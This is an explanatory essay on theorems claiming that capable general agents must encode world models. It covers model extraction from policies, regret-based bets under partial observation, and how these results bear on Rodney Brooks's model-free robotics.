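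The researchers applied this to Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, after training agents on only four target positions for its fingertip. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Better agents had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's performance and the error in its extracted model. Their models were also more useful for planning towards new goals, with a correlation of 0.95. This shows that agents can learn an accurate model without being trained to do so, but the evidence comes from one simple task and relies on Q-values, which contain more information than the choice of action alone.

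### Are the goals too unusual?

No owner would set a cleaning robot the goal of getting over a sill on at most 3 of 10 attempts. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about*, a blog post accompanying the paper by Harwood and colleagues, describes maximising a reward as a more conventional goal in AI theory. The paper's bit counts show that a policy optimal for one such reward reveals far less about the environment. The post notes that an agent can achieve many goals without full information about the world, so success at these goals can't show that it has a complete model.

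Richens and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism. They state the theorem for agents that can achieve every goal up to depth *n*, but their proof uses only about *n* goals for each transition. They expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, and leave finding them to future work. They also give a more ordinary example of a goal with alternatives, in which a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the repair is difficult, finding the engineer is the better choice.

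If the engineer is available half the time and an optimal maintenance robot attempts the repair, the repair must work at least half the time. The robot's choice therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of a successful repair, but this is only one bound, for one course of action. The proof uses goals that test every transition's probability against a range of values, and a robot in ordinary use may never face most of those goals.

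Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, objects that the goals have too many alternatives. The robot's goal joins every possible sequence of successes and failures with "or", which gives 1,024 sequences for 10 attempts and more than a quadrillion for 50. The number of possible goals also grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

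He shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, the outsider could offer the robot a choice between crossing the sill at the first attempt and failing *s* times in a row. The chance of crossing is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.34, and the chance of four is 0.24. An optimal robot therefore chooses three failures over one crossing, but one crossing over four failures. These two choices place the probability of crossing between 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the 10-attempt goals gave. With longer goals of this kind, the error shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n* if δ is below one half. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment, but with weaker guarantees.

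So the theorem doesn't depend on goals as complicated as those in the original proof. Another observation by Cifuentes is harder to answer. Because the goals set no deadline, the robot could wander around the house at random between attempts and still return to the sill eventually, so it needs no skill at navigation. Its only intelligent decision is the first one, when it judges which alternative is more likely. In effect, the outsider asks the robot to bet on a transition probability and infers the probability from the bet. This is a legitimate proof, and an agent that can achieve every goal can achieve these. But it doesn't show that finding one's way around a house, or any other familiar skill, requires a model of transition probabilities.

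### Agents that toss coins

The theorem also assumes that the agent never randomises. Cifuentes extends it to agents that do, if δ is below one half. For a transition with probability 0.5, goals of depth 101 and δ = 0.1, his error bound is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

The limit of one half matters because the robot could toss a coin to decide whether to beep or flash. One alternative succeeds with probability *P*(*X* ≤ *r*) and the other with the remaining probability, so the coin gives the robot a 50% chance of success whatever the probability of crossing the sill. That is at least half the best possible chance, so the robot satisfies δ = 0.5 on all of these goals even though its choices reveal nothing about the crossing probability.

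This weakens the claim that even agents with high failure rates must have accurate models. An agent that never randomises must reveal the transition probabilities even if it succeeds at only a tenth of the best possible rate, but an agent that chooses by tossing a coin can succeed at half the best possible rate without revealing them at any goal depth. Cifuentes attributes this limit to the use of goals with only two alternatives, so different goals might avoid it.

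### Competence without a guarantee

*World Models in Pieces* argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical transitions, such as a bottleneck through which many routes pass. A robot that crosses the sill every day may predict its chances there accurately but be unable to predict what would happen in the attic. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that a general agent is competent everywhere, and instead certifies the agent's model piece by piece, where the agent is good enough to justify it.

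If an agent does not meet the standard on a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would meet it. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that it gets over the sill 60% of the time. It then switches at *r* = 6 instead of *r* = 3, and an outsider who assumed it was competent would wrongly conclude that the true probability was 0.6.

Richens and colleagues think it is better to start by assuming that agents are competent than by assuming that they have models, because competence can be measured. But an outsider who measured it by watching the robot make hundreds of attempts at the sill could count how often it got across. Extraction would be useful mainly when the outsider has good evidence that the agent is competent and no easier way to observe the environment.

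### Finding the model, the goal or the policy

Richens and colleagues see their extraction procedure as completing a set of three related problems. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy, and extraction recovers the model from a policy and its goals.

| Method | What the researcher starts with | What the researcher finds |
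|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | Model and goal | Policy |
| **Inverse reinforcement learning** | Model and policy | Goal |
| **Extraction** | Policy and goals | Model |

Inverse reinforcement learning and extraction have a similar limitation. A robot's optimal behaviour in one house may not reveal its exact reward, because several different rewards could explain the same behaviour. A researcher has to see optimal behaviour in several environments to identify the reward completely, just as extraction requires seeing how the agent acts on several goals to identify the environment completely.

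People had also derived beliefs from choices long before machine learning. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a representation theorem, which says that someone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if maximising expected utility according to some set of beliefs. Those beliefs don't have to be true, so the robot that overestimates its chances at the sill could satisfy all his axioms. Richens and colleagues add that one can even fit a model and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random, although such an agent needs no model.

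The theorem recovers the true probabilities because, unlike Savage's, it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. The paper also describes a version closer to Savage's, which assumes that the agent would meet the standard in the environment as the agent believes it to be. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's beliefs. In this version, δ measures how far the agent's actions depart from its own beliefs, for example because it plans badly. An outsider using this version would correctly conclude that the mistaken robot believes its chance is 0.6.

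Savage's theorem requires an agent to have a preference order over all its possible actions. This version requires less, because a policy gives only the agent's preferred action. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't help prove that agents need one.

### New goals and new environments

An agent can be general in at least two ways: by achieving a familiar goal when the environment changes, or by achieving new goals in a familiar environment. The theorem by Richens and Everitt covers changes to the environment and yields a causal model. The 2025 theorem covers new goals and yields transition probabilities, which contain less causal information.

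Suppose that each time the robot mops, there is a 30% chance that the floor floods and the wheels slip, and a 70% chance that neither happens. As with the hot machine and the stopped fan, either event might cause the other. The transition probabilities are the same whichever causes the other, and a robot that knows them can plan for any goal that involves floods and slipping. For example, it can work out whether to mop before or after cleaning the carpet.

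If its owner fits tyres that never slip, however, the robot has to know whether slipping causes floods or floods cause slipping in order to predict whether there will still be floods. In general, when two variables change in the same step, almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either one causing the other.

Transition probabilities still contain some causal knowledge, because they predict the effect of an intervention, such as the robot mopping, and don't just record which events tend to occur together. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to achieve new goals.

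They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The tyre example shows that it requires some extra knowledge. But Richens and Everitt's original theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, so an agent covered by that theorem may know nothing about the effects of its actions. Showing that an agent that adapts to new environments knows everything known by one that adapts to new goals, and more, would require a set-up that covers both.

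### A model in the policy

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem establishes a model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", so it doesn't show that the agent plans with the model. They also make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their conference poster is titled *General agents need world models*, but the published paper's title makes the weaker claim that such agents "contain" them.

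Like the technician with a note taped to her desk, the robot could follow a rule: beep if *r* is 3 or more, otherwise flash. This rule is all it needs for goals with 10 attempts.

The rule stops working when the number of attempts changes. With 20 attempts the robot should switch at 6, and with 500 it should switch at 150. It could store a separate threshold for each number of attempts, but storing 0.3 and calculating the threshold would be much simpler. A list of separate rules covering every transition and many kinds of goal would soon become impractically long. A real agent with limited memory would therefore plausibly store something like the transition probabilities. This argument depends on memory being limited, though, and the theorem sets no such limit.

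Extraction can also miss knowledge in an agent that plans badly. Its behaviour would suggest a poor model, but researchers might find a good one by examining the activity inside its network. Richens and colleagues point out that when an agent does meet the standard, the information must be somewhere in its network, since the network's activity determines the policy. Their theorem therefore gives researchers a reason to look for a model, but they can't learn from it where the model is or what form it takes.

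## Average performance, partial observation and memory

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that never randomise, do reasonably well at every goal up to some depth, and see the full state of their environment. Few real agents meet all these conditions. Many learning algorithms produce policies that randomise, most systems fail some tasks completely, and a robot in the hall can't see into the kitchen. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, from the August 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proves selection theorems that require none of these conditions.

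### Regret on a bet

Nayebi turns prediction into betting. Suppose a household robot outside a closed kitchen door has to bet yes or no on whether someone will open the door within a minute if it beeps. The robot places its bet, then beeps, and wins if it was right.

In general, a test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow them. Let *p* be the probability of the event, and let *m* = |*p* − ½| be its distance from even odds. The agent may randomise, so let *w* be the probability that it gives the answer less likely to be correct.

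1. The better answer wins with probability ½ + *m* and the worse one with probability ½ − *m*.
2. The agent therefore wins with probability (1 − *w*)(½ + *m*) + *w*(½ − *m*) = ½ + *m* − 2*mw*.
3. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible, is 2*mw*/(½ + *m*) = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

If the door opens 75% of the time, *m* is 0.25 and the regret is two-thirds of *w*. A robot that always says no has a regret of 2/3, because it wins 25% of its bets instead of 75%. If the door opens 51% of the time, always saying no gives a regret of only 0.04, so we can infer little from low regret about bets that are close to even.

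A bet is clear if *m* is at least 0.25. A wrong answer on a clear bet has a regret of at least 2/3. If the agent's average regret over all its bets is 0.05, the probability that a bet is both clear and wrong is at most 0.05/(2/3), or 0.075. If half the bets are clear, the agent gets at most 15% of those wrong.

The limit is on average regret, so the agent can fail some bets completely. But the tests must include clear cases of both kinds, because if the door nearly always opened, a robot that always said yes would have low regret without telling the two kinds apart.

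### Transition probabilities from average regret

For agents that see the full state, Nayebi uses the goals from the 2025 theorem, such as getting over the sill on at most *r* of the next *n* attempts or on more than *r*. He assumes only that regret is low on average over all transitions and all values of *r*.

A robot that randomises has no single switching point, so the outsider adds up the probabilities with which it chooses "more than *r*" across all values of *r*. The outsider then subtracts one half and divides by *n* to estimate the transition probability. With 500 attempts, an optimal robot with a 0.3 chance of crossing would choose "more than *r*" for the first 150 values of *r*, so the estimate would be 149.5/500, or 0.299.

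With the same definition of a clear case, the average error over all transitions is at most

√3/√*n* + 1.5 × average regret,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/*n*. With 500 attempts and an average regret of 0.05, this comes to about 0.15. Longer goals shrink only the first part, because an agent that does well on average can be badly wrong about some transitions however long its goals are.

This guarantee is weak in a large environment. Suppose a robot in a house with 20 states always chooses "at most *r*", whatever the transition. The chances of reaching the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.05. For each transition, the robot's regret averages less than the transition's probability, so its overall average regret is below 0.05. Because the robot always makes the same choice, an outsider would estimate every probability as zero. The average error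 would be 0.05, well within the theorem's limit.

A trivial model therefore satisfies this theorem unless the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states. For partial observation, Nayebi also requires the tests to include clear cases of both kinds, but the theorem for full observation does not. That theorem would be more informative if the average gave extra weight to transitions that actually happen.

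### Goals an agent can achieve without knowing it

When an agent can't see the full state, randomising can help. Suppose two rooms look identical to a robot with no memory, and it has to turn left in one and right in the other to get out. It will get stuck in one of the rooms if it always turns the same way, but it will eventually escape from either if it tosses a coin each time.

Cifuentes, who extended the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise, proved that his version also holds under partial observation, with the same error bound. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot with no working sensors couldn't tell whether it was at the sill or had just crossed it. The goals set no deadline, so the robot could still achieve them by choosing the likelier alternative and then moving at random, without ever finding out that it had.

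Cifuentes finds this result counterintuitive. He suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make it false, since moving at random would no longer be the best strategy. He also considers goals stated in terms of what the agent observes. If every state looked the same, the best policy for such goals wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover those probabilities from the policy. He leaves open how much an outsider could recover in less extreme cases.

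Nayebi's tests concern the agent's observations. They follow predictive-state representations, a 2001 approach that describes a system's state as a set of predictions about what an observer would see after various actions. Nayebi defines a predictive world model as any internal mechanism that is enough to determine, at least approximately, the probability of each test event from the agent's history. Two environments with different hidden workings count as the same if they lead to the same predictions.

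His first theorem for partial observation averages the betting inequality over histories and tests. He concludes that good performance selects for a mechanism that can decide many such bets. This conclusion is modest, because an agent with low regret wins nearly as often as possible and so must usually pick the likelier answer. The inequality quantifies how often.

The agent also does little in these tests beyond answering, after which the environment carries out the fixed sequence of actions, so the theorem is about agents that predict well. Nayebi replies that any agent can privately commit to one of two incompatible plans before it acts. This is true of some tasks. For example, a robot choosing between waiting at the kitchen door and going round through the garden is in effect betting on whether the door will open. But a robot vacuuming an empty hall may never face such a choice.

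### Two histories that end at the same door

We can learn more about what is inside an agent from the bets when it can't answer them from its current observation alone. Suppose in one history the robot saw its owner go into the kitchen and shut the door. In another, it saw the owner leave the house. In both, it now sees the same closed door. If it beeps, the door opens with probability 0.75 after the first history. After the second, the probability is 0.25, because someone else may be in the kitchen.

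If the robot's memory is the same after both histories, it has to answer in the same way.

| Robot's answer | Regret, owner in kitchen | Regret, owner out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always yes** | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| **Coin toss** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Always no** | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

If the agent says yes with probability *q*, its regret is ⅔(1 − *q*) after the first history and ⅔*q* after the second. The average is 1/3 whatever *q* is, so the agent can do better only by remembering where the owner went.

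Nayebi's memory theorem applies this reasoning to random draws of a test and a pair of histories that end in the same observation. If, in 30% of draws, the robot's memory merges two histories that call for opposite clear bets, its average regret is at least 0.1. By the same bound, a robot with an average regret of 0.05 merges such histories in at most 15% of draws.

Wentworth's theorem about the smallest sufficient memory applies only to optimal agents, whereas Nayebi's covers agents that make mistakes. Yamin and colleagues also allow mistakes, but their agent must come close to the best possible result for every goal in every environment. Nayebi's theorem requires only that the agent's shortfall from the best possible result be low on average.

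The theorem shows that an internal state must vary with the hidden situation and affect the agent's choice, which is part of what a model in the used-representation sense requires. It also excludes memories that never vary, provided the evaluation includes enough conflicts like this one. But the memory can be very crude. The robot could store a single bit meaning "say yes at the kitchen door" and nothing about its owner. It also doesn't have to distinguish every pair of histories with different prospects. If the door opened with probability 0.95 after one history and 0.55 after another, yes would be the better answer in both cases, so the robot could treat them the same.

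### Why simple bets hide probabilities

An outsider can't work out the probabilities from the robot's answers to these bets. Suppose a cupboard is either full or empty and its contents never change. Before the robot opens it, the chance that it is full is 0.6 in one house and 0.9 in another. For any sequence of actions, the robot will see one series of pictures if the cupboard is full and another if it is empty (or the same series if it never looks inside). The best answer to any bet is yes if the event includes the first series, and no otherwise. This rule holds in both houses, so even a perfect robot would answer every possible bet the same way in each.

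Nayebi uses an environment of this kind to prove that no outsider can, in general, recover an agent's predictions from simple bets. Longer tests don't help, because looking into the same cupboard 500 times gives the same result each time. At the sill, by contrast, each attempt is a fresh trial, so the number of successes in 500 attempts depends strongly on the crossing probability.

The outsider can solve this by repeatedly offering the robot a choice between betting that the cupboard is full and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, using a different ticket each time. Suppose there are ten tickets, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal robot prefers the bet to the six worst tickets in the first house and to the nine worst in the second. Dividing these counts by ten gives 0.6 and 0.9.

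With *K* evenly spaced tickets, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4*K*²). Taking square roots gives the following limits on the root-mean-square error for ten tickets.

| Average regret | Limit on the typical (root mean square) error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |

An outsider can therefore extract a model from the agent's choices, but a regret of 0.05, which was low enough to limit wrong answers on clear bets, guarantees very little here, because slightly misjudging a probability adds so little regret. A robot that mistakes a 0.6 chance for 0.7 chooses wrongly only when the ticket's chance lies between the two. Of the ten tickets above, only the 0.65 ticket does, and the robot loses 0.05 on it, or an average of 0.005 over all ten.

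An outsider can use the tickets to find the probabilities of particular events, one at a time. To recover a compact rule for updating all the predictions, Nayebi assumes that the probabilities of a finite set of core tests summarise everything relevant about the history, and that these probabilities change by fixed linear equations after each action and observation. If regret is low enough, the outsider can recover the equations by offering tickets on the core tests and on versions of them that begin one step earlier. The outsider has to do this after as many suitably different histories as there are core tests. Nayebi expects this method to suit limited tasks that can be reset and rerun, and single predictions to be more practical for agents in open-ended settings.

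### Interventions without counterfactuals

Knowing the exact transition probabilities is not enough to answer some causal questions. Suppose the kitchen door opens half the time when the robot beeps and half the time when it flashes its lamp instead. In one house, the person in the kitchen responds to either signal on a random half of occasions and to neither on the rest. In another, the person responds only to beeps on a random half of occasions and only to flashes on the rest.

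The robot can't tell the houses apart by trying the two signals, since each signal opens the door half the time in both houses. Suppose it beeps and the door opens. If it had flashed its lamp instead, the door would have opened in the first house but not in the second. No experiment can settle whether the lamp would have worked, because nobody can replay the same moment with the other signal.

Nayebi proves with a similar pair of models that knowing the effects of every action doesn't, in general, answer counterfactual questions. Even optimal performance on all the goals he considers therefore can't show that an agent can answer such questions. Doing so takes a fuller causal model that specifies the hidden random factors and what each would lead to under every action. But if nothing is random, an agent that knows what each action leads to also knows what would have happened if it had acted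 differently.

### Modules, regimes and matching memories

Nayebi derives three corollaries from the memory theorem by adding assumptions about the tests. His descriptions of them go further than the mathematics.

In the first corollary, the tests fall into separate blocks, for example one about doors and another about the robot's battery. Low average regret then limits how often, within each block, memory can merge histories that call for opposite clear bets. If the average regret is 0.01, this can happen in at most 6% of draws from a block that makes up half the tests, but in up to 30% of draws from a block that makes up a tenth. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". The result doesn't show that the agent has separate parts for doors and batteries, because one undivided memory holding both kinds of information would also satisfy the corollary.

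The second concerns an evaluation that switches between regimes, such as working weeks, when the owner is usually in the kitchen, and holidays, when the owner is away. If the same test has clear but opposite answers in two regimes, an agent with low regret must usually have different memories in them. The paper's abstract describes these as "persistent regime-tracking variables resembling functional primitives of emotion". Nayebi compares the variables to moods that influence attention and learning across many tasks, though he says his claim is about function, not feelings.

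The corollary shows only that the agent's memory differs between regimes when such a bet comes up. It doesn't show that a single variable is responsible, or that this variable affects anything else the agent does. A robot that kept a raw video of its day and worked out the regime again for each bet would also satisfy the corollary.

The third is about two agents that face the same evaluation. Their memories match, apart from the labels, under these assumptions:

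- The regret of both agents approaches zero.
- Neither memory distinguishes histories that have the same set of clear bets.
- If two histories differ in their clear bets, at least one test has opposite clear answers for them.

One robot might store "owner in" where the other stores "1". The proof is short because, under these assumptions, each memory makes exactly the distinctions that the bets require, so the two memories make the same distinctions.

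The corollary depends heavily on the second assumption, which would fail for a robot that also remembered the colour of its owner's coat. The third assumption is also demanding. Suppose the door opens 80% of the time after one history and 60% after another. Only the first is a clear case, so the two histories differ, and the assumption then requires some other test to have opposite clear answers for them. Nayebi offers the corollary as a possible explanation of why different neural networks often develop similar representations, and why some of these resemble activity in brains. The corollary would explain this only if training made networks discard nearly everything that their tasks don't need.

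### Models of part of the world

Nayebi stresses that necessity is relative to the task, since no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

*World Models in Pieces* proves that some agents can't be competent everywhere. If an agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, never randomises and isn't optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is a sufficiently deep goal on which its success rate falls below 1 − δ times the best possible. A suboptimal agent can still meet the 2025 theorem's standard, because that theorem lets agents remember what has happened. An agent with memory could be optimal at every goal but one and only slightly worse than optimal at that one.

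To certify a single transition, the paper uses goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. For a true probability of 0.3, 50 attempts and a δ of 0.1, the certified estimate is within 0.04 of the true value, compared with a limit of 0.07 from the 2025 theorem. However, the main certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks it against the agent's choices, so it can audit an agent in a known environment but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

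Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a theorem that recovers transition probabilities only for affordances, which are actions that reliably have their intended result in a given situation. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot whose gripper is next to the block, but not for one across the room. The recovered model is partial because the agent need not know what happens when it tries an action that won't work.

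They still assume that the agent never randomises, but allow it to exceed its regret limit on some tasks. These failures may make a robot switch back and forth between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*", so the outsider picks the single switching point that matches the most choices. Suppose the robot keeps its regret, measured as a difference, within 0.1 on at least 95% of tasks. With 500 attempts, by their formula, the chance of an error above 0.045 is less than 1 in 2,000.

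The formula requires failures on different tasks to be independent, which is often unrealistic because mistakes that come from a false belief tend to cluster. If the robot believes its chance of getting over the sill is 0.35 when it is really 0.3, it switches at *r* = 175 instead of 150. It then chooses wrongly for only 25 of the 501 values of *r*, or about 5%, but these values are consecutive and the outsider's estimate is wrong by 0.05.

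Khetarpal and colleagues also show why an agent might want a partial model. Suppose a robot has 50 possible actions, only 5 of them are affordances, and its task requires one particular sequence of six actions. Trying random sequences of all 50 would take more than 15 billion attempts on average, compared with 15,625 if the robot used only the 5. But if the task requires an action outside those 5, the search never succeeds, so they keep a small chance of trying the other actions.

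The researchers tested partial models with a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A large language model predicted the result of each action. In one version, it first listed the possible actions, using rules written into its prompt by the researchers. One rule was that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. With three blocks, the search with this list found a reward after an average of 2.75 simulations, while the search without it found none within its budget of four. The averages come from only four runs, and the search with the list made slightly more calls to the language model (about 43, against 40). The experiment suggests that a partial model can help a planner. It doesn't test whether competent agents develop such models themselves, because the researchers supplied the rules.

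## Whether the theorems refute the claim that intelligence needs no world model

The theorems don't refute what Rodney Brooks claimed about his robots. They count more against his hope of extending the same approach to human intelligence, because people pursue long, unfamiliar goals and sometimes have to commit to a choice before seeing the results. Even in that case, the theorems establish only that an agent's behaviour encodes a model. Brooks objected to models that a robot consults before acting, and only experiments on an agent's inner workings can show whether it consults one.

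### What Brooks denied and what he allowed

In later work, Richens, Everitt and other colleagues argue against a second paper that Brooks published in 1991, *Intelligence without Representation*. They say he proposed that all intelligent behaviour can emerge in agents that never learn explicit representations of the world. Brooks's own hypothesis was weaker. He called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". University at Buffalo lecture notes titled *Brooks* suggest that this may allow for representation in language, problem-solving, reasoning and memory.

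Brooks built robots without a central model for the other parts to consult. He built them in layers, each of which linked sensors to motors by itself. In Allen, an early robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and the third picked a distant place and headed for it. If Allen swerved around a chair, the third layer corrected its course afterwards, so that layer must have kept some record of where it was going. Brooks did not object to such inner states. The layers consisted of simple machines with a few states, timers and a register or two for storing numbers.

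A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its vision system drove it up to a can but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm started moving when the wheels stopped, and the fingers closed when something came between them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks pointed out that a person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

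Rodney Brooks accepted that a robot could use a map. Maja Matarić, who worked in his laboratory, built a robot called Toto that stored each landmark as a separate small process with links to its neighbours. When someone gave Toto a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the links, and Toto followed the signal back. Toto had a model of its surroundings and used it without a central planner.

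### Theorems that Brooks could accept

Several theorems imply that robots like these have models, in senses that Brooks had no reason to reject. A reflex that always gives the same response to the same state is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. For a constant disturbance, the model that the internal model principle requires is an integrator, which is one number in a register.

The theorem about attributed beliefs comes close to Brooks's position. The notes in *Brooks* quote the view that representations appear "only in the eye or mind of the observer", and equate it with Dennett's intentional stance, which also inspired the theorem. Virgo and colleagues see their approach as closer to the study of dynamical systems than to traditional computational accounts of the mind, because the models they describe arise from how an agent and its environment interact and aren't needed to explain that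 interaction.

The theorems about memory challenge the claim more strongly. Nayebi's household robot has to bet on whether someone will open the kitchen door, and it can do well only if it distinguishes two histories that end with the same view of the closed door. It could store the difference in a register like those in Brooks's robots, or in its surroundings. If it leaves its brush beside the door whenever its owner goes in, the two histories end in different observations, and its memory can be the same after both.

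### "No model-free path"

Richens and colleagues direct their 2025 theorem at Brooks. They grant that recent model-free agents, which generalise across many tasks, have largely borne out his view. But they dispute the reason for avoiding models, which is that learning an accurate model of the real world is extremely hard and model-free learning seems to avoid that difficulty. If the policy of every general agent determines the transition probabilities, producing such an agent must be at least as hard as learning those probabilities. They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this favours designs with an explicit model.

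This argument is the strongest against Brooks because it doesn't depend on finding a task at which his robots fail, but it uses "model-free" in two senses. In machine learning, the term describes the training method, not what the trained network contains. The theorem allows model-free training to produce a general agent, provided the agent ends up with a model that can be extracted from it. Richens and colleagues hope to extract models from capable model-free agents. If training produces the model anyway, a programmer may have less reason to build one in.

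If Brooks is right that nobody can obtain a complete and accurate model of an open, changing world, the theorem implies that no agent in that world achieves the required competence at long goals, whether or not it has a model. Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They say that agents with a guaranteed level of performance are effectively limited to domains whose dynamics are feasible to learn. In other domains, an agent will need to keep learning as it acts, and it can learn no faster than it can interact with the world. This brings them somewhat closer to Brooks, whose robots relied on continual contact with their surroundings.

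### The lookup-table objection

The theorem treats an agent as a function from histories and goals to actions. A table that lists an action for every combination of history and goal is such a function, so a robot that looked up its actions could satisfy the theorem as well as one that planned. The philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. He argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, however well it talks.

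A defender of the theorem can reply that the table still contains the information in the model, since whoever filled it in must have known the transition probabilities or found out by trial which entries worked. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent can be competent without any information about its environment. But Herbert's builders also knew a lot about drink cans, and put that knowledge into the shape of its hand. Brooks didn't deny that a designer, or evolution, has to fit a creature to its world, only that the creature must then consult a description of that world.

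How plausible the table is depends on which goals it has to cover. The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For each combination, the agent in the proof chooses between two first actions, once for every threshold *r*. With 500 attempts and a fixed starting state, that makes about a million choices. A table storing one bit for each would take up 125 kilobytes, which would fit on any memory card.

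But someone who wanted to compress the table would store only the switching point for each combination. That point gives roughly the transition probability, so the compressed table is a model of the environment.

No one could build a table covering all the goals in the theorem. A sub-goal can be any set of state-action pairs, to be reached now, next or eventually. With 100 pairs, there are 3 × 2¹⁰⁰ goals with just one sub-goal, or about 4 × 10³⁰. At most 500 nonzero probabilities describe the whole environment, because each of the 100 pairs has at most five possible results. A table learned from a million goals would also have no entry for a new one.

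Limits on memory and training, which the theorem doesn't include, therefore make a table very unlikely in a real agent. But the agent needn't store a tidy list of probabilities instead. Li and colleagues note that the network trained on Othello relied on brittle heuristics as well as its internal record of the board. An agent with neither a full table nor a full model may rely largely on useful shortcuts.

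### Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents

Brooks's robots fall far short of the theorem's standard. Herbert, for example, only collected cans, so nobody could ask it to visit three rooms in a given order. Two of the best-known examples of competent behaviour with no evident model also fall far short. Virgo and colleagues mention both as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem.

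Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, described imaginary machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and a motor-driven wheel on each side. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, turning it faster in brighter light. If a lamp is to the left, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle curves towards the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer. If someone uncrosses the wires, the vehicle turns away. An onlooker might say that the first vehicle is attacking the lamp and the second is afraid of it. Switching the lamp off stops both, since neither stores anything about where the lamp was.

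Randall Beer's simulated agent is harder to dismiss as a reflex. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), it must catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds by moving from side to side. It has seven distance sensors and a small neural network, whose connections Beer set by simulated evolution. The agent first moves underneath the object, then scans back and forth across it, and finally stays or moves away. When Beer swapped one shape for the other partway down, he found that the agent committed gradually to catching or avoiding the object.

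The network's activity carries traces of earlier glimpses, so the agent isn't responding only to what its sensors detect now. But it gets much of its information by moving and looking again, as Brooks recommended.

The 2025 theorem covers neither example, because neither agent takes a goal as an input. Giving them a choice of immediate goals wouldn't change much, since the companion theorem shows that even perfect performance on such goals doesn't limit what any single transition probability could be. The model accuracy that the 2025 theorem requires also increases gradually with goal depth. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a detailed model in an insect, and it identifies no point between insects and people at which one becomes necessary.

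### Choosing before the outcome is known

Brooks's robots often succeed by sensing their surroundings again. The goals in the proof of the 2025 theorem exclude this strategy by design. This is an inference from the structure of the proof, and neither Brooks nor Richens and colleagues describe it this way.

In the earlier example, a cleaning robot with a 0.3 chance of getting over a sill had to either beep and then cross on at most 3 of 10 attempts, or flash a lamp and then cross on more than 3. Without the signals, the robot only has to cross on at most 3 attempts or on more than 3, which it will do whatever happens.

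Suppose instead that the robot signals after its tenth attempt. It can count how often it got across and give the right signal every time, even if it knew nothing about the sill beforehand. A robot that knows the exact probability but has to signal before its first attempt succeeds only 65% of the time. The choice reveals a probability only because the robot has to make it before seeing the results.

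The proof is still sound, but the result affects Brooks's position only to the extent that ordinary tasks also require an agent to commit early. Some clearly don't. A cricketer can catch a high ball on its way down by watching it and running so that the angle of his gaze stays roughly constant. He doesn't have to work out where it will land, because he can correct his course until the last moment.

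A hard penalty shot reaches the goal in under half a second, so the goalkeeper often has to choose a side before he can tell where the ball is going. His choice shows only which side he thinks the kicker is more likely to pick. To estimate how likely he thinks that side is, an observer would have to vary the stakes and watch him choose again.

Even an agent that very often commits to actions in advance may need little knowledge to do so. A rapid eye movement typically takes less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for vision to correct it on the way, so the brain has to set its size in advance. To do this, the brain needs a well-calibrated link between the target's position and the pull of the eye muscles, but it doesn't need to simulate the room.

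Richens and colleagues suggest that danger could have forced animals to learn models, because an animal that might die can't rely on repeated attempts at a task. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't easily support it. The theorem assumes that an agent can always get back to any state, which rules out death, and the accuracy of the extracted model comes from goals with many attempts at the same transition. If a monkey has one chance to jump a gap or take the long way round, an outsider can infer only a single comparison between two risks from its choice.

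People face many more kinds of commitment than animals do. They choose a career, sign a mortgage or launch a spacecraft, and they can think through choices they have never made before. The theorem challenges Brooks's larger ambition most strongly here. But people also work hard to avoid committing themselves, using trial periods, pilot schemes and refundable tickets. How often they must commit before seeing how a choice works out is an empirical question.

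### The Watt governor

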